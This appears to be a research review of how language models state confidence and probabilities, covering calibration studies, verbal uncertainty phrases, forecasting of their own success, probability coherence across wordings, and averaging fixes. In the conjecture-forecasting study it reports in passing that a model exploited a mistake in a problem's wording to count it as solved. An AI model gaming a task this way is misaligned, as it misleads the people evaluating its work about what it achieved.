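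Pretraining tends to calibrate the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens "True" and "False", but not the percentages it states. It trains the model to write "95%" as often as people do in similar texts, and people who write that they are 95% sure may be right much less than 95% of the time.

In *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue that a model learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right. Their position paper promotes a different type of model, and all three have ties to a company, Duo Dimensio. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that stated confidence may be "learned rhetoric". Neither argument shows that the stated probabilities are wrong, but nothing in the mechanism forces them to match how often statements are true, so researchers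 have to measure whether they do.

In most of the studies below, the model states the probability that its own answer is right, so the AUROC measures how well the stated probabilities separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

### The early studies

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They made about 10,000 training examples from addition and subtraction problems, each with GPT-3's own answer and a target percentage equal to its accuracy on that type of problem. This is a rough label, since an easy problem of a hard type gets a low target even if GPT-3 always solves it.

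They then tested the model on two other kinds of problem: questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", and multiplication and division problems. The table gives Brier scores.

| Source of the probability | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token probability of the answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
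| Token probability of "True", after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| The same number for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The stated numbers were clearly best on the first set and worst on the second, where a constant did slightly better. GPT-3 found the first set much easier than its training problems, with a median accuracy of 65% against 21%. All the methods were underconfident there, the stated numbers least of all. The experiment shows that a model can learn to state useful probabilities about its own answers, and that some of this carries over to new problems. It doesn't show that stated numbers are generally better than token probabilities. (Developers have since used other training methods, which come later.)

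Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked whether models that already had training on human preferences could state good probabilities without any extra training. This mattered because such training often damages token calibration. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat on trivia, science exam questions and TruthfulQA. The companies did not provide token probabilities for most of these models, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer. These are their ECE figures for GPT-4:

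| Source of the probability | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated with one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated with four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

In the last row, GPT-4 gave four possible answers with a probability for each, and the researchers used the most probable one. Naming alternatives seems to lower the model's confidence in its top answer. Most of the other models also did better with stated probabilities, but Claude 1 did slightly worse on two of the three datasets when it stated a single guess.

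*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reached a much more negative conclusion. It tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 70B on eight datasets, including school math, dates, sports, law and business ethics. The models mostly gave probabilities between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. When asked simply for an answer and a confidence, the models had an average ECE ranging from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4. The average AUROC was 0.51 for GPT-3, close to guessing, and 0.63 for GPT-4.

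One of their results is a real case of a low ECE with no discrimination. When GPT-4 worked through school math problems step by step, it got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% confidence every time. The ECE was only 0.064, but the stated confidence did not help identify the wrong answers.

### Why Tian and Xiong seem to disagree

The two conclusions are compatible because Tian and colleagues make a relative claim, while Xiong and colleagues make an absolute one. A stated probability can be better than the share of agreeing samples and still be poor, as GPT-4's figures on TruthfulQA in the table above show.

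The choice of models and questions accounts for part of the difference. Xiong and colleagues included two weak models, GPT-3 and Vicuna, and many of their questions needed several steps of reasoning. GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.66 on school math but 0.22 on SVAMP, an easier set of math problems. Tian and colleagues' questions mainly tested factual recall.

The prompt also affects calibration. Tian and colleagues got many of their best results by asking for several guesses. When Xiong and colleagues used a prompt of this type with GPT-3.5 on five of their datasets, the average ECE was 0.18, compared with 0.41 for the plain prompt.

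The measures Tian and colleagues use also make their results look better. Their ECE squares the gap between confidence and accuracy, so if every group of answers were overconfident by 0.3, they would report 0.09 where Xiong and colleagues would report 0.3. Their "AUC" is the average accuracy when one keeps only the most confident answers, taken over every possible share to keep, not the AUROC. A model that is right 90% of the time but states its confidence at random would get about 0.9 on this measure and 0.5 on AUROC.

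Xiong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question five times and used the agreement between the answers as the confidence. This raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.93 on school math and from 0.56 to 0.73 on average over five datasets, but it takes about five times as much computation.

### Stating confidence after reasoning

Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that having a model reason step by step did not improve its stated probabilities. Models at that time had little or no training in long reasoning. Reasoning models, which became common from late 2024, try several approaches, check their results and go back when something looks wrong.

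*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same base, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered a question and then placed its confidence in one of ten ranges, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Two of the six datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, mainly test factual knowledge. Long reasoning improves accuracy little on these two, which makes the comparison fairer.

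| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, ordinary | 0.718 | 0.129 | 0.769 | 0.517 | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, reasoning | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.491 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| GLM-4, ordinary | 0.814 | 0.084 | 0.675 | 0.640 | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1, reasoning | 0.824 | 0.029 | 0.777 | 0.570 | 0.209 | 0.721 |

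On NonambigQA, both reasoning models answered fewer questions correctly than their ordinary counterparts, but their confidence was better on both measures. Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model was better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. However, their tables show identical results on all the datasets for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode. This looks like an error, so the count needs some caution.

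They also tested which part of the reasoning helps. They edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning on TriviaQA and had the model state its confidence again. When they removed the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence, the ECE rose only from 0.042 to 0.063. When they removed the detours and left only the steps that led directly to the answer, it rose to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning (0.150). So considering alternatives seems to matter more than thinking about confidence. This fits the earlier result that asking for several guesses helps.

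Ordinary models also benefited when the prompt included three examples of this kind of reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.80.

Other studies found that more reasoning makes calibration worse. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), the ECE of OpenAI's o3-mini increased by 7 percentage points between the lowest and the highest reasoning setting, and Claude's by 2 points. ECE also increased on the questions that the models got wrong at every setting. Accuracy on those questions is always zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence, and the increase means that the models stated higher confidence in wrong answers. *Don't Think Twice!* (2025) compared models' confidence in statements about climate science with the confidence levels that experts had given them, and longer reasoning again led to more overconfidence. Access to search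 brought accuracy to 89.3%, compared with 48.7% for the best reasoning model without it.

The papers made different comparisons, which helps reconcile their results. Yoon and colleagues mainly compared reasoning with no reasoning or very simple reasoning, while the other two papers compared long reasoning with longer reasoning. When Yoon and colleagues forced their models to continue reasoning after they had finished, calibration did not reliably improve either. A plausible explanation is that the model first considers real alternatives, then mostly finds more support for the answer it has already chosen.

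### Stated confidence in the models of 2026

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions that they had written themselves and kept private. Each question had four options, and the model chose one and stated a probability from 0 to 100. A quarter of the questions were about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. The others asked for exact calculations, for particular words in well-known books, or for things that the model had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

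Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% gets an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores of the 15 models, at 0.103. Five models did worse than the random guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small but recent model, which scored 0.367. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one, which again suggests that some reasoning helps but adding more does not.

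The researchers also tested one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, and scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar score, but the volunteer's confidence was much more informative, because the Brier score also depends on how many answers are right. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so it could have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143 by stating 82.7% for every answer. Its actual score was 0.040 better than that. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, so the same strategy would have scored 0.208, and the volunteer did 0.103 better. With only one person, we can't say how typical this is.

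On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated about 25%, though they were right more often than that. This underconfidence is mild and fairly harmless, whereas Xiong and colleagues saw overconfidence in 2023. These models sometimes state low numbers when they obviously lack the information.

Models are less likely to state low confidence when they have found what looks like an answer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions they had to answer by working with evidence, in a "clean" and a "buried" condition. GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence for nearly every answer. In the clean condition, these answers had an average stated confidence of 98.5% and were right 82.9% of the time. In the buried condition, the figures were 98.4% and 81.4%. Only five answers in the buried condition had stated confidence below 90%, and four of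 them were wrong, so low stated confidence was informative but very rare. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated a wider range of probabilities. It was close to calibrated in the clean condition and mildly overconfident in the buried one.

Some research has found more encouraging results when models judge a supplied item, which is closer to asking whether a given statement is true. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) asked models whether portraits were real or AI-generated. Most of the models tested in June 2026 were overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick stated an average confidence of 87.5% but was right 58.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, had an average confidence that differed from its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Its Brier score was 0.073, and Fable 5's was 0.070. This task still differs from judging a factual statement,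 because a model can look at the portrait but not at the event that a statement describes.

In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), models judged whether a text was faithful to its source. The verdicts of newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched their stated confidence better than those of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer models were more consistent in this sense, though their verdicts could still be wrong.

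### Phrases such as "unlikely"

Chatbots usually express uncertainty in words. A reader who sees "side effects are unlikely" has to translate "unlikely" into a rough probability, which may differ from the probability the model would state.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability each of eleven expressions describes, from "impossible" to "certain", and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, and gave very similar probabilities for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. People also disagree with each other about this word, with some taking it to mean close to zero and others close to 50%.

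For most other expressions, the models' numbers were somewhat higher than people's. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their average probabilities would add up to 100. They add up to 85 for people and about 96 for models, so the models place the two words about 5 points higher on average. A person who reads "unlikely" will therefore tend to imagine a lower probability than the model associates with the word. The evidence that this bias is larger for negative expressions is weak, although the abstract describes it as a problem of those expressions. The difference was about 2 percentage points, at the edge of statistical significance, and was no longer significant when the models also had to explain their answers.

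Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models use the expressions consistently. They gave a model a number, asked for a phrase that describes it, and then separately asked the same model which number the phrase stands for. If the model ignores the original number x and always answers 50, its average error is 25 points, because x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Some error is unavoidable even for a consistent model, since it has a limited set of phrases. With k phrases spread evenly over the scale, each covers a range of 100/k points, and the average distance from the middle of a range is a quarter of its width:

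smallest average error = 25 / k

GPT-5.5 gave 15 different numbers in the second step, so its smallest possible error was about 1.7 points. Its actual error was 4.5 points. Claude Opus 4.5 had an error of 6.6 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had an error of 15.0. Four small models had errors above 25 points, the error from always answering 50, and one of them, Mistral-7B, did no better than chance. We learn very little from whether such a model writes "likely" or "probable".

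The test used expressions on their own, so it could not show how an accompanying statement affects the number a model gives. Belem and colleagues, cited by Petridis and colleagues, found that models give the same phrase a higher number when it accompanies a statement they treat as true. People do this too, but much less.

A developer with labelled examples can assign a probability to each confidence phrase by counting how often answers given with that phrase are correct. Tian and colleagues did this with ChatGPT. On science questions, the ECE was 0.166 when they interpreted the phrases using a survey of 123 people, and 0.064 when they used each phrase's observed accuracy. When ChatGPT gave a single guess and stated its confidence as a number, the ECE was 0.234.

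### Forecasting

A model that states 99% for "Paris is the capital of France" may just be relying on having seen that sentence thousands of times. This is a good reason to state 99%, but it means that tests on known facts partly measure how common the facts are in the training data. A model cannot remember the outcome of an event that has not happened yet, so it has to work out a probability from general knowledge, such as how often similar events have happened.

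*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested a model's forecasts of its own success. On 12 August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and stated a probability for each. Over the next three weeks, the same model family tried to solve them, with access to the web and calculation software.

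The 100 problems were meant to be unsolved, but eight turned out to have solutions from before the forecasts, and the model had wrongly described five of these as open. The researchers removed the eight, along with three that had no clear true-or-false form and two where the model had exploited a mistake in the wording. The model solved nine of the remaining 87.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
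|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The average stated probability was 0.617, which implies about 54 solved problems, but the model solved only nine. The Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the 0.25 from stating 50% every time. The AUROC, however, was 0.714, above the 0.5 expected from random ranking. The model solved four of the 17 problems with a stated probability of at least 75% (24%), compared with 7% of the rest. With only nine successes, the AUROC is quite uncertain, and some of the problems were closely related, so several successes may come from one idea.

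The researchers' request may have made the overconfidence worse, because the model had to supply 100 problems with a probability of at least 50%. If it had known of only 20 that deserved such a number, it would have had to exaggerate the other 80 to complete the list. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because even the problems rated above 80% were solved only a third of the time. Khaitan and colleagues say the model often mistook a plausible first step for a full proof.

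Predicting one's own success at mathematics is a narrow kind of forecasting, and this study included no human forecasters. Comparing models with people requires giving both the same questions, because a Brier score depends heavily on how predictable the events are.

Forecasting tournaments provide such a comparison. An early one, Metaculus's third-quarter AI benchmark, tested whether AI could outpredict humans. The reading list *'GPT calibration' tag* on gwern.net, which covers work up to 2024, lists the answer as "No". That result is too old to apply to current models. ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with members of the public and with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Its leaderboard shows the current standings, which change as events are decided and new models enter.

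### Facts, reasoning problems and future events

Three of the 2026 studies tested versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, though not always at the same setting. The gap between its stated confidence and its success rate was about zero for portraits, 16 percentage points for questions answered from evidence, and 51 points for open conjectures. No single figure describes how well a model is calibrated, even within the same year.

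When a good current model states a low probability for a single fact, that is worth taking seriously, but a high probability is weaker evidence than it appears. In the question-answering study, about one in six of the answers that GPT-5.6 Sol stated with near certainty were wrong. Most of this evidence concerns answers the model chose itself. There is much less evidence about the probabilities current models state when someone else supplies the statement, as with Kalai's birthday.

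For problems that need reasoning, it is better to ask for the probability after the model has worked through the problem than before. Beyond a moderate amount, more reasoning can increase the model's confidence without making its answers more accurate. In the 2023 experiments with GPT-3.5, agreement between several independent attempts was a better guide to whether an answer was correct than a single stated probability. The difference may not be as large for reasoning models and would need testing.

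For future events, the conjecture study supports using the stated probabilities to decide what to try first, but not to predict how many attempts will succeed. It provides little evidence about elections, prices or other events outside the model's control, because the model can't overestimate its own success when it isn't the one making the attempt.

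## How the wording of the question changes the probability

The probability that a statement is true should not depend on how the question is worded. If a model gives 0.7 to "The bridge opened in 1932", it should give 0.3 to the negation, "The bridge did not open in 1932", because exactly one of the two is true. It should also give 0.7 to a paraphrase, such as "1932 was the year the bridge opened". Probabilities that meet these conditions are **coherent**.

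### Why 0.7 and 0.5 cannot both stand

Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.7 and its negation a probability of 0.5. The answer about the negation implies a probability of 0.5 for the statement, so someone who accepts statements rated above 0.6 will accept or reject this one depending on which question they asked.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, test for such conflicts with the Dutch book, an old idea from the philosophy of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair but together lose money whatever happens. If one ticket pays $1 when the statement is true and another pays $1 when it is false, someone who trusts both of the model's probabilities will pay $0.70 for the first and $0.50 for the second. They spend $1.20 and get back $1.

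The two numbers are also less accurate than they need to be. Taking 0.1 off each makes them sum to 1, and the total squared error falls whether the statement is true or not:

| Probabilities for statement and negation | Error if the statement is true | Error if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) cites a general proof that for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth.

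Coherent probabilities can still be far from the truth. A model that gives 0.97 to "Adam Kalai's birthday is 15 June" and 0.03 to the negation is coherent but badly wrong. A model that answers 0.5 to everything also passes this test, because its probabilities for a statement and its negation always sum to 1.

The test needs no answer key, which helps most with forecasts, where the truth may not be known for months. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues built a set of consistency checks for forecasting models. The checks measure how much a trader could be guaranteed to win by betting against a model's answers to related questions. Models with more consistent forecasts tended to have better Brier scores.

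### How often models break the rules

Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B and the older Qwen-2.5-32B on 30 sets of questions adapted from ForecastBench. Ten sets paired a question with its negation, and ten paired it with a paraphrase. The other ten raised a threshold step by step, since a stricter condition can't be more likely than a looser one. When the researchers asked every question in a separate chat, the models broke the rule in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. Here are some of the failures:

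| Model | Question | Answer | Related question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before 1 September 2026? | 35% | Will China not do so? | 88% |
| Gemma-4-31B | The same | 15% | The same | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Will conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% |
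| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Will Russia control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026? | 60% | At least 75%? | 80% |

The failure rates probably overstate the problem. The researchers counted any total other than 100% as a failure, so Gemma's 95% on Taiwan counts as much as Gemini's 123%. They also sampled the answers with some randomness, so a model can give two different numbers even to the same question. A few of the pairs are also not exact opposites. In one pair, the first question is whether Elon Musk will be removed as chief executive of Tesla before 2027, and the second is whether he will still hold the job on 1 January 2027. If he resigns, the answer to both is no, so a coherent forecaster could give probabilities that sum to less than 100%.

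When the researchers asked the related questions one after another in the same chat, Gemini's answers broke the rules of probability in 10% of the sets and Gemma's in one set out of 30. They conclude that the models can apply these rules but have no common set of beliefs that carries over between chats. This is a reasonable reading, but coherence within a chat is also easy to achieve, because the model can subtract its earlier answer from 100%. Gemini could have followed its 35% for a blockade with 65% for no blockade, or its 88% for no blockade with 12% for a blockade. Both pairs are coherent, but the user would still not know whether the risk is 35% or 12%.

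These tests used only stated probabilities. In another part of the study, a game of 20 Questions, Filbry and colleagues read token probabilities from models without reasoning and had reasoning models state theirs. The reasoning models were much more consistent, but the two groups differed both in whether they reasoned and in how their probabilities were obtained, so we can't tell from this whether stated probabilities are more coherent than token probabilities.

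Zhu and Griffiths found a more regular kind of incoherence in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models. They used 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England, and asked separately about each event and about combinations of the two. One of the rules they checked is

P(rainy) + P(cold but not rainy) = P(rainy or cold)

The left side tended to be too high, as it does when people answer such questions. Larger models deviated less, but no model was fully coherent.

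Zhu and Griffiths explain this by a pull towards 0.5. In their account, a judgement behaves like an estimate from N imagined cases, mixed with a prior of strength β that favours the middle. If q is the underlying probability, the average answer is

(N × q + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, a coherent probability q becomes 0.8q + 0.1. Suppose the coherent probabilities are 0.5 for rainy, 0.2 for cold but not rainy, and 0.7 for rainy or cold. They become 0.50, 0.26 and 0.66. The first two should add up to the third, but they now add up to 0.76 because their sum includes the extra 0.1 twice, while the third includes it only once.

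A model can pass a test that the probabilities it gives a statement and its negation sum to 1, even if all its probabilities are too close to 0.5. For example, if 0.9 for a statement is pulled toward the middle to 0.82, the same pull moves 0.1 for its negation to 0.18, and the two still sum to 1.

Nobody seems to have repeated these event pairs on current models, but *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) applied related tests to seven such models in October 2026. The models passed the simple checks, including the one on negations, in almost every case. These results may differ from those of Filbry and colleagues because Potash tested newer models, and because his questions come with records from which the model can work out an answer, such as a table of counts or a log of inspections. For questions about Taiwan, the model has to estimate a number by judgement. Potash's results therefore don't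 show that current models would be as coherent about ordinary facts they have to recall.

A harder rule did expose differences. Suppose a claim comes from a source that may be careful or careless, and the model has to infer which from the source's past reports. The probability of the claim should then be

P(careful) × P(claim, if careful) + P(careless) × P(claim, if careless)

If the model gives the careful case a probability of 0.6 and the claim 0.9 in that case, and gives the careless case 0.4 and the claim 0.5 in that case, the claim's overall probability should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate call and compared the result with the model's direct answer. The two differed on average by only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. In log-odds, the average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5,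 0.26 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. A log-odds gap of 0.34 in the example would mean a direct answer of 0.80 instead of 0.74.

For all seven models, larger gaps tended to come with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this is unavoidable, because two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A large gap is still a useful warning when nobody knows the right answer, but it doesn't show which number to keep. Where Gemini's answers conflicted strongly, the calculated probability was closer to the truth 64% of the time, while for Haiku the direct answers had the smaller average error.

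### Leaning towards "Yes"

A model may also favour "Yes" whatever the question is. We can describe this with the log-odds. Let a be the log-odds that the model would give a statement without any bias, and b its lean towards "Yes". If the lean is the same for both questions, then

log-odds of "Yes" for the statement = a + b
log-odds of "Yes" for the negation = −a + b

A positive b raises both probabilities, so they sum to more than 1. If b is the same for every statement, the AUROC does not change, but calibration gets worse and temperature scaling can't correct this.

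POPE (Li et al., 2023), the best-known test for this bias, asks vision-language models questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" The object is there for half of the questions. Li and colleagues chose the absent objects in three ways: at random, from objects that are common in the whole collection, and from objects that often appear with something in the picture. The last kind is the hardest, because a dining table makes a chair plausible even when there is none.

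A model that always answers "Yes" gets 50% of POPE's questions right and identifies every object that is present. In 2023, two open models, LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl, answered "Yes" to almost everything. These errors are wrong judgements rather than invented content. Later versions of LLaVA did much better, so the 2023 results don't show how strongly current models lean toward "Yes". POPE scores yes-or-no answers rather than probabilities, so a good score does not show that a model is calibrated.

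In the text examples above, some pairs of probabilities sum to more than 100% and some to less. On the Taiwan question, Gemini's two probabilities sum to 123% and Qwen's to 110%, but Gemma's sum to 95%.

### Evidence stated as fact or as hearsay

Some changes of wording ought to change the probability. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short description of a scene and asked how likely a statement about it was. In separate calls, the prompt also contained a sentence that made the statement more or less likely, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". An anonymous report is weaker evidence, so a sensible reader would change their probability less after "Someone said that".

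Jhang measures the movement as half the difference between the probabilities after the supporting and opposing sentences. The table gives it in percentage points. It also includes results from a prompt that asked for five estimates with weights instead of a single estimate; Jhang averaged the five. "Extreme answers" are those of at most 5% or at least 95%.

| Model | Movement, stated as fact | Lost when reported | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Change in movement with five |
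|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 42.0% | 4.9% | −13.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 2.0 | 29.6% | 4.3% | −7.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 14.4% | 4.2% | −2.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 25.2% | 14.4% | −2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 24.0% | 17.5% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 32.3% | 23.3% | −3.7 |

Hearsay reduced the movement in probability by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 model configurations that Jhang tested. The effect was unclear for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B. We can't say whether the reductions are the right size, because the data record only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability.

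Part of the reduction comes from sentences that move the probability in the wrong direction, rather than from smaller moves in the right direction. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share of sentences that moved it in the wrong direction rose from 7.9% to 12.5% when the prompt attributed them to someone instead of stating them as fact. In one case, a small Gemma model gave 80% to a statement about two college football players. The probability fell to 0% when the prompt stated that the players are all 10 years old, but rose to 100% when the prompt attributed this claim to someone. Jhang suggests that the model dismissed the claim as incompatible with college football, but that should have left the probability near 80%.

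Asking for five estimates cut the number of extreme answers in every configuration. It also made the two small models at the top of the table much less responsive to the evidence, with OLMo's movement falling by about two thirds. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no measurable loss of responsiveness. Models often state too much confidence, so fewer extreme answers may be an improvement, but the experiment can't show that the moderate answers are better calibrated because it has no true probabilities to compare them with.

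Jhang also repeated some prompts word for word. Single estimates from the same prompt differed by 9.6 points on average for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol. With a small model, a difference of several points between two paraphrases may not be caused by the wording at all.

### What averaging repairs

The obvious remedy for a conflict between a statement and its negation is to ask about both and take the average. With p for the statement and n for the negation, the corrected probability is

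(p + 1 − n) / 2

Suppose a model answers "Yes" with probability 0.7 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation. Averaging 0.7 and 1 − 0.5 gives 0.6 as the probability that the statement is true. Averaging the log-odds instead, by taking half the difference between the two log-odds for "Yes", exactly removes a constant lean towards "Yes", because a constant added to both cancels. This also gives 0.60 here, but the methods diverge near 0 and 1. With 0.99 for the statement and 0.30 for its negation, the plain average is 0.845 and the log-odds average is 0.94.

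On the Taiwan question, the plain average of each model's two answers is 23.5% for Gemini and 17.5% for Gemma, a gap of 6 points, whereas their answers to the original question were 20 points apart. One example is weak evidence, but it shows how much of a disagreement between models can come from the wording.

Averaging the two polarities doesn't remove errors that affect both symmetrically. The wrong birthday, with answers of 0.97 and 0.03, still gets 0.97, and the pull towards 0.5 that Zhu and Griffiths describe remains. Averaging can also spoil a good answer. If the word "not" doesn't affect a model's answers, and it gives 0.9 to both a true statement and its negation, the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.9 is 0.5. It therefore makes sense to check the sum of the two answers before averaging, because a total of 1.8 instead of 1 is a reason to distrust both.

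Averaging the probabilities from several paraphrases helps with a different problem, which is that answers vary from one wording to the next. The squared error of the average is never larger than the average of the squared errors. For example, if a true statement gets 0.6 in one wording and 0.8 in another, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while the squared error of the averaged probability, 0.7, is 0.09. Averaging therefore does at least as well as picking a wording at random does on average, though one of the wordings may do better.

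How much scatter there is to remove depends on the model. Potash asked some of his questions in three wordings ("What is the probability that...", "How likely is it that..." and "Estimate the probability that...") and divided the gaps between direct and calculated answers into two parts. The noise changes with the wording, while the persistent part stays. If the noise is independent from one wording to the next, the typical gap after averaging over k wordings is

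√(persistent² + noise² / k)

Potash's estimates for three models then give these gaps, in log-odds:

| Model | 1 wording | 3 wordings | 10 wordings | No noise left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

GLM and Gemini appear almost equally incoherent with one wording. Using ten wordings removes most of GLM's incoherence but less than half of Gemini's, because Gemini's answers conflict in much the same way whatever the wording. These estimates are rough, and the two models' margins of error overlap for the incoherence that persists across wordings. Potash found no link between the length of a model's reasoning and its coherence, so more reasoning is no substitute for more wordings. Using ten wordings also doesn't correct a false fact that a model has learned, because the model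 will repeat it in all ten.

### Adding an "unknown" option

A forced choice between "Yes" and "No" hides the difference between a model that has evidence on both sides and one that has none. Neither answer fits a statement that rests on a false assumption, such as one about the second novel of a person who wrote only one. Adding a third option, "I don't know", lets the model assign probability to an answer other than "Yes" or "No".

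*Clustering Zero-Shot Uncertainty Estimations to Assess LLM Response Accuracy for Yes/No Q&A* (Franck, Vennos and colleagues, 2025) tries this with GPT-4 on 9,427 yes/no questions based on Wikipedia. GPT-4 answered in free text, and BART, a much smaller model, then assigned probabilities to "Yes", "No" and "I don't know". These probabilities therefore describe how BART interpreted GPT-4's answers, not GPT-4's own confidence. For "Is Sanskrit the first language of the world?", to which the correct answer is no, they were 0.41 for "Yes", 0.34 for "No" and 0.25 for "I don't know".

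The researchers sorted the results into four groups:

| Group | Share of questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probably "Yes" | 51% | 88.4% |
| Probably "No" | 24% | 77.1% |
| Unclear | 25% | 59.4% |
| Probably "I don't know" | 1% | not scored |

The third option, "I don't know", identified very few of the difficult questions. Only about 1% of questions landed in its group, while a quarter of all questions had no clear answer and an accuracy not far above 50%. The pattern of all three probabilities was more informative than the "I don't know" label alone. Franck and colleagues also set a cut-off so that, for 90% of questions, the correct answer would be among the labels scoring above it. For 91% of the unclear questions, all three labels passed the cut-off, so the user learns only that the model can't help.

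Offering "Unknown" as an answer also changes what the probabilities mean. Suppose a model gives 0.06 to "Yes", 0.04 to "No" and 0.90 to "Unknown" for one statement, and 0.57, 0.38 and 0.05 for another. Rescaling "Yes" and "No" to sum to 1 gives "Yes" 0.60 in both cases, which hides the difference. The 0.06 also shouldn't be read as the probability that the first statement is true, because "Unknown" describes the state of the evidence, and the statement is still either true or false. A high "Unknown" is better used as a reason to abstain. Anyone who needs a probability for every statement still needs labelled examples to measure how often statements with a given pattern of answer probabilities are true.

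## Training a model to give calibrated probabilities

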